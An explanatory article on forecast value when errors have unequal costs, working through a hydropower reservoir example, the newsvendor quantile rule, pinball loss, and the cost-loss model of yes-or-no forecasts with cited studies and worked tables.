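# Probabilistic and deterministic forecasts when errors have unequal costs

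## Forecasts, decisions and the cost of error

A deterministic forecast gives a single value, such as the amount of water that will run into a reservoir next week, or a yes or no, with no statement of uncertainty. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each possible outcome. People use both to make decisions, and the choice between them matters most when an error in one direction costs more than an equal error in the other, as is common in reservoir operation, flood warning and electricity trading.

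A hydropower operator with a full reservoir must set the releases for the coming week. Because the reservoir is full, the ideal release equals the inflow. The turbines already run through the hours of peak demand, when power sells for £50 per megawatt-hour, so any extra water has to run off-peak, when power sells for £40. If the operator releases too little and the week is wet, the surplus goes over the spillway and earns nothing. If the operator releases too much and the week is dry, power that could have been sold later for £50 is sold for £40. With water measured by the electricity it can generate, in gigawatt-hours (GWh, a thousand megawatt-hours), each GWh released too little costs £40,000 and each GWh released too much costs £10,000. These prices are invented, but *The application of sub-seasonal to seasonal (S2S) predictions for hydropower forecasting* (Graham, Browell and colleagues,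 2021) includes a similar trade-off in its cost model of a Scottish reservoir.

A loss function gives the cost of each combination of decision and outcome. The operator's is £40,000 per GWh of shortfall or £10,000 per GWh of excess. These costs are asymmetric because a 1 GWh shortfall costs four times as much as a 1 GWh excess. Real loss functions are hard to find in print. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, looked for weather-dependent decisions already written down as cost functions and found none. They suggest that the real ones are often commercially or politically sensitive. They made up their own instead, including a frost-protection task in which, at one setting, a missed frost costs 7 and needless protection costs 3.

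### What the operator might know

Suppose a forecasting centre runs its weather model ten times from slightly different starting conditions. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The ten runs convert to inflows of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 7, 8 and 9 GWh. Seven runs point to a dry week and three to a wet one.

A quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability. Five of the ten runs lie below 3.5 GWh, so 3.5 is the 0.5 quantile, or median. Eight lie below 7.5 GWh, so 7.5 can serve as the 0.8 quantile, although with only ten runs any value between 7 and 8 could. If the centre publishes a single number, probably the median (3.5) or the mean (4.5), that number is a deterministic forecast.

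Without these forecasts, the operator could still use a climatological forecast, which is based only on the historical record for that place and time of year and is the usual "no forecast" baseline. If half of all past weeks at this date brought less than 3 GWh, the climatological median is 3 GWh.

The critical ratio depends only on the costs. It is the cost per unit of deciding too low, divided by the sum of the unit costs of deciding too low and too high, which here is 40/(40 + 10), or 0.8. This ratio is the quantile on which to act, so this operator should release the 0.8 quantile, about 7.5 GWh, which is more than twice the median.

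### Expected cost, and one decision at the end

The argument for such a large release is based on expected cost, which is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Grouping the dry runs at 3 GWh and the wet runs at 8 GWh reduces the sum to two terms.

| Release | Dry week, 3 GWh (chance 0.7) | Wet week, 8 GWh (chance 0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GWh | £0 | £200,000 | £60,000 |
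| 8 GWh | £50,000 | £0 | £35,000 |

The expected cost of the smaller release is 0.7 × £0 + 0.3 × £200,000 = £60,000. The expected cost of the larger one is 0.7 × £50,000 + 0.3 × £0 = £35,000. The operator should therefore choose the larger release, even though a dry week is more than twice as likely as a wet one.

People sometimes object to probabilities on the ground that a manager needs an answer and cannot release 30% of a decision. But the sum above ends in one release. Raeth and Ludwig write the general rule as

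$$\delta_c(F) = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim F}\,[c(a, Y)]$$

where $F$ is the forecast distribution, $Y$ the outcome, $a$ an action and $c$ the loss function. The rule takes in a whole distribution and returns the single action with the lowest expected cost.

Yes-or-no decisions work the same way. The cost-loss ratio is the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss that protection prevents. A shopkeeper near a river who can spend £1,000 moving stock upstairs to save £10,000 of it has a ratio of 0.1. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, derive the rule that such users should act when the probability of flooding exceeds their ratio. They show a forecast from the morning of 11 February 1998 for the White Cart Water, a river that runs into Glasgow. It gave a 20% chance that the river would pass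 the flood level six hours later. The shopkeeper should have moved the stock, while a neighbour with a ratio of 0.3 should have stayed put. The river did pass the level, but that doesn't make the neighbour's decision wrong, and one flood isn't enough to tell whether 20% was the right figure.

Expected cost in pounds is a suitable measure for a user who can absorb the losses from a bad week. Other users may care more about the worst case, which the loss function then has to include. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that a risk-averse farmer may respond sensibly to an accurate forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed with a lower expected yield. This choice lowers the farmer's average profit but still leaves the farmer better off.

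Some problems have a property called certainty equivalence, meaning that acting on the mean outcome is as good as acting on the whole distribution. This would be true for the operator if the cost grew with the square of the miss, at the same rate in both directions. How often real problems come close to this is an empirical question. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, doubts that flood and water managers can rely on it, because their utility functions (loss functions with the sign reversed) are rarely linear or continuous. It cites Lake Como in Italy, where a scheme that uses the full predictive distribution has guided the lake's operation since 1997. In contrast, Affognon, Ndiaye and Mendy (2026), in *Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali*, ran 50 paired simulations of a reservoir in the Senegal River basin and detected no cost advantage for a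 policy that allowed for random inflows over its deterministic equivalent. They also name the representation of extreme inflows as their model's main weakness, which may partly explain why they detected no advantage.

### Accuracy, reliability and value

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches the forecaster's judgement. Quality is how closely forecasts match what happened. Value is how much decision makers benefit from using the forecasts.

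A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of a wet week but publishes "dry" fails on consistency, whether or not it rains. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty also "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value". Whether this strong claim holds for value depends on the user's costs.

Accuracy and reliability are both aspects of forecast quality, but a forecast can easily have one without the other. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists in the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), uses an invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts as an example. Rain fell on 105 days. The forecasts correctly predicted rain on 82 of them, missed the other 23 and gave 38 false alarms. They correctly predicted no rain on the remaining 222 days. Accuracy is the level of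 agreement between the forecasts and what happened. Its simplest measure is the share of forecasts that were correct, which here was 304 out of 365, or 83%.

Reliability, also called calibration, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Brown gives the example that, over all the occasions with a forecast probability of 0.20, the event should occur 20% of the time. Reliable probabilities are safe to use in expected-cost calculations, but they are not necessarily informative. It rained on 29% of days in that invented year, so a forecaster who announced a 29% chance of rain every day would have been reliable, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone choose which day to paint a fence.

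A forecast's value depends on how much it helps the user. The guide gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value because nobody there was planning for rain. A model that correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms but puts them in the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet may still help a forecaster writing the public bulletin. According to the guide, deliberately forecasting fog too often may be justified at airports, where a missed fog costs a great deal. Murphy warned that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear and may not be monotonic, so a better score on one measure can come with a worse result for the user.

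Cassagnole, Ramos and colleagues (2021) tested part of this on reservoirs in *Impact of the quality of hydrological forecasts on the management and revenue*. They took observed flows from ten French catchments for 2005 to 2008, generated artificial seven-day forecasts of controlled accuracy and reliability, and fed them to a model that schedules hydropower. They then compared revenue with what perfect forecasts would have earned. Forecasts that were inaccurate and repeatedly too high lost the most revenue, forecasts that were repeatedly too low lost less, and ensembles whose only fault was too narrow a spread lost the least. Overall, the losses were about 1% to 3% of revenue, which amounts to millions of euros. Overestimating inflow reduced revenue more than underestimating it, the reverse of the invented operator's case. Which error is more expensive therefore depends on the particular reservoir,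 its constraints and its prices.

Value also differs between users of the same forecast. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a one-day-ahead deterministic forecast of unusually warm temperatures at weather stations had positive value for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had positive value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. Raeth and Ludwig compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one and found that their ranking could change even between seemingly similar decisions.

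### The question and the terms of a fair test

For the invented operator, the sum over all ten runs shows how much is lost when the same underlying information is reduced to one number. Forecast value here means the reduction in the user's average cost from using a forecast instead of the baseline, which is the climatological median.

| Basis of the decision | Release | Expected cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
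| Climatological median | 3 GWh | £70,000 | £0 |
| Deterministic forecast (median of the runs) | 3.5 GWh | £62,500 | £7,500 |
| Deterministic forecast (mean of the runs) | 4.5 GWh | £52,500 | £17,500 |
| Probabilistic forecast (0.8 quantile) | 7.5 GWh | £40,000 | £30,000 |

If the ten runs represent the real chances, reducing them to their median costs this operator an expected £22,500, and reducing them to their mean costs an expected £12,500. An experienced operator would add a margin to the median, but could not work out its size from the figure of 3.5 GWh alone. Ten runs that all lay between 3 and 4 GWh could have the same median, and the operator would then need almost no margin.

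All the rows except the climatological one use the same ten runs, which makes the comparison fair. If the single number came from a better weather model than the probabilities, the test would mix the effect of the format with the effect of the model. Verkade and Werner avoided this by deriving their probabilities statistically from the deterministic river forecasts, so that both formats contained the same errors. In their *Response to Referee Comments by Anonymous Referee #2* (2011), they note that flood agencies often use a high-resolution weather forecast for the single value and a coarser one for the probabilities. They concede that the ranking of the two formats might then change. Graham and colleagues also use one system, taking the median of their probabilistic forecast as the deterministic one.

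*MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of six-hour rainfall forecasts, puts deterministic and probabilistic forecasts on a common scale by treating a deterministic forecast as an ensemble with one member, so that its probabilities can only be 0 or 1. Both formats can then be scored the same way, but the scoring alone can't correct for a difference in the underlying models.

The value of forecasts depends on the baseline they are compared with, so the baseline needs as much care as the forecasts. In the invented year of rain forecasts, let a needless precaution cost 1 and a missed rainy day 10. Following the forecasts costs 38 for false alarms and 230 for misses, 268 in all. Never taking precautions would cost 1,050, and taking them every day would cost 260. The forecasts therefore save 782 compared with never taking precautions, but cost 8 more than taking them every day. Published scales use different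 baselines. Verkade and Werner set zero at "no warning" and one at perfect forecasts, while *MW-Nowcast* sets zero at the better of always acting and never acting, chosen from climatology alone. For rare floods the two baselines are nearly the same, because hardly anyone would gain by protecting every day. For common events they can differ widely.

Any forecast looks better when compared with a weak baseline. Aitken and colleagues encountered this problem when forecasting the start of the Indian monsoon, a date that matters for planting. For a region around 18°N, the ordinary climatological record gives a 9% chance that the rains begin in the week after 26 June. The chance rises to 42% once the calculation includes what a farmer would know on 26 June, that the rains have not yet begun. The AI weather models alone did worse than this stricter baseline at longer lead times. The team blended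 them with the statistical baseline, and in 2025 an Indian government programme sent the resulting probabilities to 38 million farmers.

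## Why the best decision differs from the best single guess

The invented reservoir operator should release the 0.8 quantile of the ten runs. To see why, suppose the operator starts at 3 GWh and considers adding one GWh at a time. Each extra GWh saves £40,000 if the water for it arrives and costs £10,000 if it doesn't.

| Extra GWh | Runs with enough water | Expected saving | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
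| 4th | 5 of 10 | £20,000 | £5,000 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th (each) | 3 of 10 | £12,000 | £7,000 |
| 8th | 2 of 10 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 9th | 1 of 10 | £4,000 | £9,000 |

The seventh GWh is worth releasing, the eighth makes no difference, and the ninth loses money, so all releases from 7 to 8 GWh are equally good.

### The newsvendor rule

The same reasoning works for any distribution. Let $a$ now stand for the cost per unit of deciding too low, and $b$ for the cost per unit of deciding too high. Let $x$ be the decision, $Y$ the outcome and $F(x)$ the probability that the outcome is no higher than $x$. The expected cost is

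$$C(x) = a\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-x)^+] + b\,\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^+]$$

where the superscript + means that negative amounts count as zero. A small increase in $x$ saves $a$ per unit if the outcome lies above $x$, which has probability $1-F(x)$. It adds $b$ per unit if the outcome lies below $x$, which has probability $F(x)$. The slope of the expected cost is therefore

$$C'(x) = -a\,(1-F(x)) + b\,F(x)$$

and the best decision $x^*$ is the point where the two parts cancel:

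$$F(x^*) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The right-hand side is the critical ratio. Because $F(x)$ never falls as $x$ rises, the slope goes from negative to positive, so this point is a minimum.

The derivation holds for a distribution of any shape, provided that the user knows the distribution, costs grow in proportion to the size of the error, and the user wants the lowest average cost.

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing the demand and cannot sell leftovers the next day. Edgeworth studied it before it had that name, in *The mathematical theory of banking* (read in 1886, printed in 1888), where he worked out how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals by its depositors. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) gave the problem its modern form, with a known distribution of demand and an explicit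 penalty for running out of stock.

Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, point out that multiplying both costs by the same factor leaves the critical ratio unchanged. A user therefore needs to know only how many times worse one error is than the other, without knowing either cost in pounds. Kumar and Mouchtaki mainly examine the assumption that the user knows the distribution. A shop that sells out doesn't learn how many more copies it could have sold, so its records are weakest at high demand, which matters most to a user with a high critical ratio. They calculated that, for a standard method using 50 past observations all cut off in this way, replacing one with an observation of full demand reduced the worst-case excess cost by about 23.5%.

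### What a best guess is best for

If the two unit costs are equal, the critical ratio is 0.5 and the best decision is the median. If the cost is the square of the miss, the expected cost splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-x)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-x)^2$$

The expected squared error of a guess $x$ is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between $x$ and the mean. The user can't change the variance, and the squared distance is zero when $x$ is the mean, so the mean is the best guess for squared error, whatever the shape of the distribution. The most likely value is best when every miss is penalized equally and an exact hit isn't penalized.

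The operator's ten runs have a most likely value of 3 GWh, a median of 3.5 GWh and a mean of 4.5 GWh. Each is the best single guess under some loss function, but none is the best release under the operator's loss function.

Most forecasting research uses squared error. Granger (1969, reprinted 2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, objected that real costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. In *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, Granger (1999) attributed the popularity of squared error largely to mathematical convenience. He gave everyday counterexamples: arriving ten minutes late for a flight is worse than arriving ten minutes early, and a lecture room with 20 seats too few is a different problem from one with 20 too many.

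The mean is the best decision under squared error. It is also the best decision under other symmetric costs if the distribution is symmetric and one of two mild conditions holds: the distribution has a single peak, or each further unit of error costs at least as much as the one before. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) summarises the two theorems by Granger that establish this. Neither theorem applies when costs are asymmetric.

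### A generator's promise

A generating company must promise today how much energy it will deliver tomorrow. Its forecast of output is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 MWh and a standard deviation of 20 MWh. Each MWh that it falls short costs £40, and each MWh of surplus costs £10. (Real electricity markets set these penalties in more complicated ways.)

A promise that is too low leaves a surplus, so $a$ is £10 and $b$ is £40. The critical ratio is therefore 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2. The 0.2 quantile of a standard normal distribution is −0.84, so the best promise is 100 − 0.84 × 20, or about 83 MWh.

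| Promise (MWh) | Chance of falling short | Expected cost of shortfalls | Expected cost of surpluses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.0 | 11% | £40 | £260 | £301 |
| 83.2 | 20% | £89 | £191 | £280 |
| 90.0 | 31% | £158 | £140 | £298 |
| 100.0 | 50% | £319 | £80 | £399 |
| 116.8 | 80% | £763 | £22 | £785 |

Promising the mean costs about £399 on average, £119 more than the best promise. The last row shows the promise you get if you have the critical ratio backwards and use 0.8. That mistake costs far more than ignoring the asymmetry.

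At the best promise, the company expects to pay more than twice as much for surpluses as for shortfalls. These totals can differ because the rule only balances the expected costs of the next MWh. Promising one more MWh would add 0.2 × £40 = £8 to the expected cost of shortfalls and take 0.8 × £10 = £8 off the expected cost of surpluses.

The total expected cost changes slowly near its minimum, so a rough estimate of the costs per MWh is good enough for a problem like this one. If the company wrongly believed that a shortfall cost £30 per MWh, it would use a ratio of 0.25 and promise 86.5 MWh. Its actual expected cost would be about £284, only £4 above the minimum.

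### How much the mean costs

For normal outcomes there is a simple formula for the penalty of acting on the mean. Let $\mu$ be the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $k = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ the distance of the decision from the mean in standard deviations. Let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The expected amounts by which the outcome lands above and below the decision are

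$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-x)^+] = \sigma\,[\varphi(k) - k(1-\Phi(k))], \qquad \mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^+] = \sigma\,[\varphi(k) + k\,\Phi(k)]$$

Multiplying the first by $a$ and the second by $b$ and adding them gives

$$C = \sigma\,\{(a+b)\,\varphi(k) + k\,[(a+b)\,\Phi(k) - a]\}$$

If the user acts on the mean, $k$ is zero and the cost is $(a+b)\,\sigma\,\varphi(0)$. If the user acts on the right quantile, $k$ equals $z$, the standard normal quantile of the critical ratio. The square bracket is then zero and the cost is $(a+b)\,\sigma\,\varphi(z)$. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derived both costs. Dividing the second by the first leaves

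$$\frac{C(\text{best decision})}{C(\text{mean})} = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\varphi(0)} = e^{-z^2/2}$$

| Critical ratio | Cost of too low ÷ cost of too high | $z$ | Best cost as a share of the cost of using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2.33 | 0.07 |

Ratios equally far above and below 0.5 give the same value, so the generator's ratio of 0.2 gives 0.70, just as 0.8 does. Acting on the mean wastes only about 9% of the cost when one error costs twice as much as the other, but 93% when it costs 99 times as much.

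This percentage saving is the same for any standard deviation, but the saving in money grows by about £5.95 a day for each MWh of standard deviation. The generator saves £30 a day if the standard deviation is 5 MWh, £119 if it is 20 and £238 if it is 40. A more accurate forecast therefore leaves less money to save. The percentage is also a share of the cost of errors, which may be small compared with revenue. If power sells for £50 per MWh, 100 MWh earn £5,000, and the £119 saving is about 2.4% of that.

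The share is constant only because the costs grow in straight lines. Christoffersen and Diebold also solved a case called linex loss, in which costs grow roughly exponentially on one side and linearly on the other. With $e$ for the outcome minus the forecast and $\theta$ for the degree of asymmetry, the loss is

$$L(e) = e^{\theta e} - \theta e - 1$$

For normal outcomes the best forecast is then $\mu + \theta\sigma^2/2$, so the adjustment grows with the variance. Christoffersen and Diebold's expressions for the expected losses imply that, when $\theta\sigma = 1$, the best forecast's expected loss is 77% of the mean forecast's, and 31% if the standard deviation doubles. Users whose losses accelerate in this way have more reason to want to know the spread, especially on uncertain days.

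### Bias on purpose

In 1969, Granger proposed adding a constant to the ordinary forecast, which he described as useful but suboptimal. Christoffersen and Diebold showed that for normal outcomes, if the loss depends only on the error, the best forecast is the mean plus an adjustment that depends on the loss function and on the variance at that time. If the variance changes from day to day, so should the adjustment. They found that a constant adjustment, such as a fixed safety margin, can lead to greater losses than no adjustment if it is set for average conditions and uncertainty is unusually low.

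The generator should promise 0.84 standard deviations less than the mean. If the mean is 100 MWh, it should promise about 96 MWh when the standard deviation is 5 MWh and about 66 MWh when it is 40 MWh. A deterministic forecast would be 100 MWh in both cases because it leaves out the standard deviation.

A promise of 83 MWh would look biased to an auditor who checked whether the errors averaged zero, because output exceeds it by 17 MWh on average. Another common test fits a straight line to outcomes against forecasts and checks whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one. Granger showed in 1999 that this test is right for squared error but not necessarily for other losses. For the generator's costs, the right test is whether output falls below the promise on 20% of days and whether those days were unpredictable from what the company knew beforehand.

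Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim (2017) tried this kind of deliberate bias on car leasing in *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions*. A leasing company sets its rates by forecasting what the car will sell for at the end of the contract, and an overestimate can leave it with a loss. When they assumed that overestimates cost twice as much as underestimates, the best method that allowed for this asymmetry had decision costs about 8% lower than the best conventional method. This is close to the 9% from the normal formula. The agreement may be partly luck, because resale prices may not be normally distributed and the comparison involved different forecasting models. They also found that building the asymmetry into model fitting worked better than correcting the forecast afterwards.

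### Pinball loss

Forecasters need a way to score a quantile forecast, and the standard one is pinball loss. For a forecast $x$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\rho_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1-\tau)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x \end{cases}$$

When $\tau$ is set to the critical ratio, multiplying the pinball loss by $a+b$ gives the newsvendor cost in pounds. If the generator promises 83 MWh and produces 100, the pinball loss is 0.2 × 17, or 3.4, and multiplying by £50 gives £170. If it produces 70, the loss is 0.8 × 13, or 10.4, which gives £520. The average pinball loss over many days is proportional to the company's average bill, so the forecast that minimises it is the quantile the company needs.

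Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, connect this to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose protection costs $C$ per unit and each unprotected unit of damage costs $L$. Each unit of excess protection then wastes $C$, and each unit of shortfall costs an extra $L-C$. The critical ratio is $(L-C)/L$, or one minus the cost-loss ratio. A shopkeeper with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should therefore move the stock if the 0.9 quantile of the river level is above the flood level, which is the same as moving it when the probability of a flood exceeds 10%.

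A good score over the whole distribution doesn't guarantee a good score at the quantile a particular user needs. The continuous ranked probability score, a common overall measure, is essentially an average of pinball losses across all quantiles. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, warn that the forecast that does best on this measure may not give the lowest inventory cost when losses are asymmetric. They chose their forecast combinations based on both accuracy and inventory performance.

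### Judging a forecast whose target nobody named

A published forecast of 83 MWh could be the mean of one forecaster's distribution or the 0.2 quantile of another's. Readers can't tell which from the number alone, but they need to know to judge the forecast fairly. Gneiting argues that it isn't meaningful to ask for "some" point forecast and then score it with "some" error measure. The forecaster must know beforehand either the loss function or the functional, which is the feature of the distribution the user wants, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

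He demonstrated the problem with a simulation. Three forecasters predict a volatile daily asset value 100,000 times. The statistician knows how the values arise and always predicts the next day's true mean. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. A fourth forecaster knows everything the statistician knows, and also knows which error measure will be used to score the forecasts. Lower scores are better.

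| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Knows the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Without the fourth forecaster, the pessimist would win on two measures and the optimist on one, although neither knows anything about the next day. The statistician loses because the mean is not the best forecast under any of those three measures. Most values are small and a few are very large, so the median is less than half the mean. Absolute percentage error divides the miss by the outcome, so a high forecast on a day with a tiny outcome is penalised heavily. Relative error divides the miss by the forecast, which favours high forecasts.

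In three business surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error. He points out that this measure tends to favor forecasts that are far too low. A reservoir operator who used it to choose an inflow forecast could end up with one that is too low, which is the more expensive error.

The remedy is to match the error measure to the target, using squared error for a mean, absolute error for a median and pinball loss for any other quantile. But Gneiting proved that no error measure correctly rewards forecasts of conditional value-at-risk, which is popular in finance and averages the outcomes beyond a chosen quantile. An analyst can still calculate it from a full distribution, but can't use an average score to rank forecasters who supply only that number.

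Naming a target quantile also gives a forecast that suits only one kind of user. The generator wants the 0.2 quantile, while a buyer with the opposite costs would want the 0.8 quantile of the same output, about 117 MWh. In 1999, Granger advised providing the whole predicted distribution so that each user can work out the best forecast for their own costs.

### Skewed outcomes

River flows and rainfall are rarely normally distributed, because a few very wet periods skew the distribution upwards. The quantile rule still holds, and as Christoffersen and Diebold note, the user only has to draw the cumulative distribution and read off the value at the critical ratio. But the formula $e^{-z^2/2}$ no longer applies, and the penalty for using the mean depends on whether forecasting too high or too low costs more.

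In the exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, about 63% of outcomes lie below the mean. With a critical ratio of 0.8, the best decision costs 87% as much as acting on the mean, compared with 70% for a normal distribution. With a ratio of 0.2, it costs only 49% as much. Rare high outcomes pull the mean up, which helps a user who needs to err high and hurts one who needs to err low. A user whose ratio was 0.63 would lose nothing by acting on the mean, despite asymmetric costs.

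Knowing the spread of the possible outcomes can be very useful even without knowing the shape of their distribution. The operator's ten runs have a standard deviation of about 2.4 GWh. If the operator wrongly assumed they were normally distributed, the 0.8 quantile would be about 6.5 GWh, and the expected cost would be about £2,300 above the minimum of £40,000. Releasing the mean would cost £12,500 above the minimum, and most of that excess comes from ignoring the spread.

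The unit costs don't have to be the same along the whole scale. Suppose every GWh after the fifth were worth half as much, so that lacking it cost £20,000 and releasing it needlessly cost £5,000. The operator would still want the 0.8 quantile, because halving both expected costs for a given GWh doesn't change which is larger. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) describes the general class of losses for which a quantile is best. However, halving the cost of every miss in weeks that bring 7 GWh or more would lower the best release to 4 GWh, because those weeks would count for less in the expected cost.

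### Threshold costs

A spill may bring a cost that doesn't depend on its size, such as the cost of closing a road below the dam. Suppose the operator must pay £60,000 for any spill, on top of the value of the lost water. As before, a spill happens whenever the inflow exceeds the release.

| Release | Expected cost without the fixed charge | Chance of a spill | Expected cost with the fixed charge |
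|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 GWh | £40,000 | 20% | £52,000 |
| 8 GWh | £40,000 | 10% | £46,000 |
| 8.5 GWh | £42,500 | 10% | £48,500 |
| 9 GWh | £45,000 | 0% | £45,000 |

The best release is now 9 GWh, the highest of the ten runs. An operator who tried only small changes from 8 GWh would miss it, because releasing slightly more or less costs more.

Arrow and colleagues worked out what such a charge does in general. Let $K$ be the fixed charge for an outcome above the decision, and $f(x)$ the probability density at $x$. With constant unit costs, their condition becomes

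$$F(x^*) = \frac{a + K f(x^*)}{a+b}$$

The new term raises the decision above the usual quantile. The costs alone no longer determine the quantile, because the density appears on the right-hand side. Several values of $x$ may satisfy the condition, and some may not be minima.

Arrow and colleagues consider a case where the only cost of running out is a fixed penalty. If demand is normal with a standard deviation of one unit, and the penalty is 100 times the cost of stocking one more unit, the best stock leaves a 0.3% chance of running out. If the standard deviation is ten units and the costs are the same, the chance rises to about 5%. A user with a threshold cost like this must therefore see the distribution before choosing a quantile, whereas a user whose costs are proportional to the size of the error could ask a forecaster for the same quantile every day.

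The ten runs are a weak guide to the chance of a spill at 9 GWh. The estimate is zero only because no run went higher, and the real chance could easily be several per cent. At 5%, the fixed charge alone would add £3,000 to the expected cost of that release, and 8 GWh might then be the better choice.

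## When a deterministic forecast loses value or does harm

In the examples so far, the reservoir operator and the generating company lost money only compared with using the same forecasts better. A deterministic forecast can also leave a user worse off than having no forecast. This is easiest to see in yes-or-no decisions, where the calculation needs only four counts.

### The cost-loss model

A user can pay $C$ to protect against an event, or do nothing and lose $L$ if the event happens. Protection prevents the whole loss, and $C$ is less than $L$. This model dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the version that studies of AI weather models still use.

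Let $o$ be the share of days on which the event happens. A user who protects every day pays $C$ a day, and a user who never protects loses $oL$ a day on average. Someone who knows only how common the event is should choose the cheaper of these two defaults, which costs

$$E_C = \min(C,\, oL)$$

With perfect forecasts, the user would protect only on the days when the event was going to happen, at an average cost of $E_P = oC$. A user who follows real yes-or-no forecasts pays $C$ after every "yes" and loses $L$ whenever the event follows a "no". If $w$ is the share of days with a "yes" and $m$ is the share of days with a miss, the average cost is

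$$E_F = wC + mL$$

Richardson's relative economic value is the saving from the forecasts divided by the saving that perfect forecasts would bring:

$$V = \frac{E_C - E_F}{E_C - E_P}$$

A value of 1 means the forecasts are as good as perfect ones, and 0 means they are no better than the cheaper default. A negative value means the user would have paid less by ignoring them. Dividing every cost by $L$ leaves only the ratio $C/L$, so two users with the same ratio get the same relative value, even if one could lose a thousand times more money.

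### Which users a yes-or-no forecast helps

Suppose a forecaster issues a yes-or-no forecast on each of 1,000 days, with these invented results.

| | Event happened | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "yes" | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Forecast "no" | 40 | 860 | 900 |

A user who would otherwise protect every day behaves differently only on the 900 "no" days. Following the forecast saves $C$ on each of those days and loses $L$ on 40 of them. The user gains if $900C$ is more than $40L$, or equivalently if $C/L$ is above 40/900, about 0.044.

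If a user who would otherwise never protect follows the forecast, their actions change only on the 100 "yes" days. Protecting costs $C$ on each of those days and avoids $L$ on 60 of them, so the user gains from following the forecast if $C/L$ is below 60/100, or 0.6.

Each limit is the frequency of the event after one of the two forecasts. A yes-or-no forecast therefore beats both defaults only if

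$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{"no"}) < \frac{C}{L} < P(\text{event} \mid \text{"yes"})$$

The table below gives total costs over the 1,000 days, in units of $L$.

| $C/L$ | Following the forecast | Always protecting | Never protecting | Perfect forecasts | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42 | 20 | 100 | 2 | −1.22 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.56 |
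| 0.30 | 70 | 300 | 100 | 30 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 110 | 700 | 100 | 70 | −0.33 |

The forecast was right on 92% of days, but some users would do better to ignore it. At a ratio of 0.02, a user who follows the forecast pays 42$L$, of which 40$L$ comes from the misses, while protecting every day would cost only 20$L$. At 0.7, following the forecast costs 110$L$ and never protecting costs 100$L$, because four in ten of the expensive precautions are needless.

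Neither user has to follow the forecast. A user with a ratio of 0.02 who had seen the record would know that the event follows 4.4% of "no" forecasts, and would protect anyway. The forecast would then be worthless to them but harmless. It does harm when the user takes "no" to mean that the event won't happen.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the same two limits from the hit rate $H$, which is the share of events that followed a "yes", and the false alarm rate $F$, which is the share of event-free days with a "yes". The forecast helps if

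$$\frac{1-H}{1-F} < \frac{C/L}{1-C/L}\cdot\frac{1-o}{o} < \frac{H}{F}$$

In the invented record $H$ is 0.6 and $F$ is 0.044. (They equal the two limits on $C/L$ only because this forecaster had as many false alarms as misses.)

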